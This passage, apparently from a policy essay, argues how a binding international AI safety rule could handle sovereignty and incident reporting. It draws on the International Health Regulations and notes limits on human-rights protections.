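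Sovereignty clauses could weaken a binding rule. The Bletchley text let each state classify risks in its own way, which did no harm because the declaration imposed no duties. In a binding rule, the same words would let a government classify an embarrassing incident as minor. The International Health Regulations offer a better model. They recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws but require it to report a possible international emergency to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing it. An AI rule could similarly let each state choose who does the testing but require it to report. A reporting duty doesn't guarantee candour. China was bound by the health regulations, but critics accused it of sharing information about the first Covid cases in Wuhan too slowly.

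A clause of this kind would not stop a government from abusing AI at home. Ebner and colleagues want human rights built into the design of incident reporting, but China and other states that prefer to leave rights out might then refuse to sign. A narrower safeguard would be to publish the testing methods and forbid officials to use the access they gain under the rule for political checks. Even if everyone obeyed the rule, it would give a Uyghur student in Xinjiang some protection from engineered pathogens without making it easier for her to ask a chatbot about her own culture.
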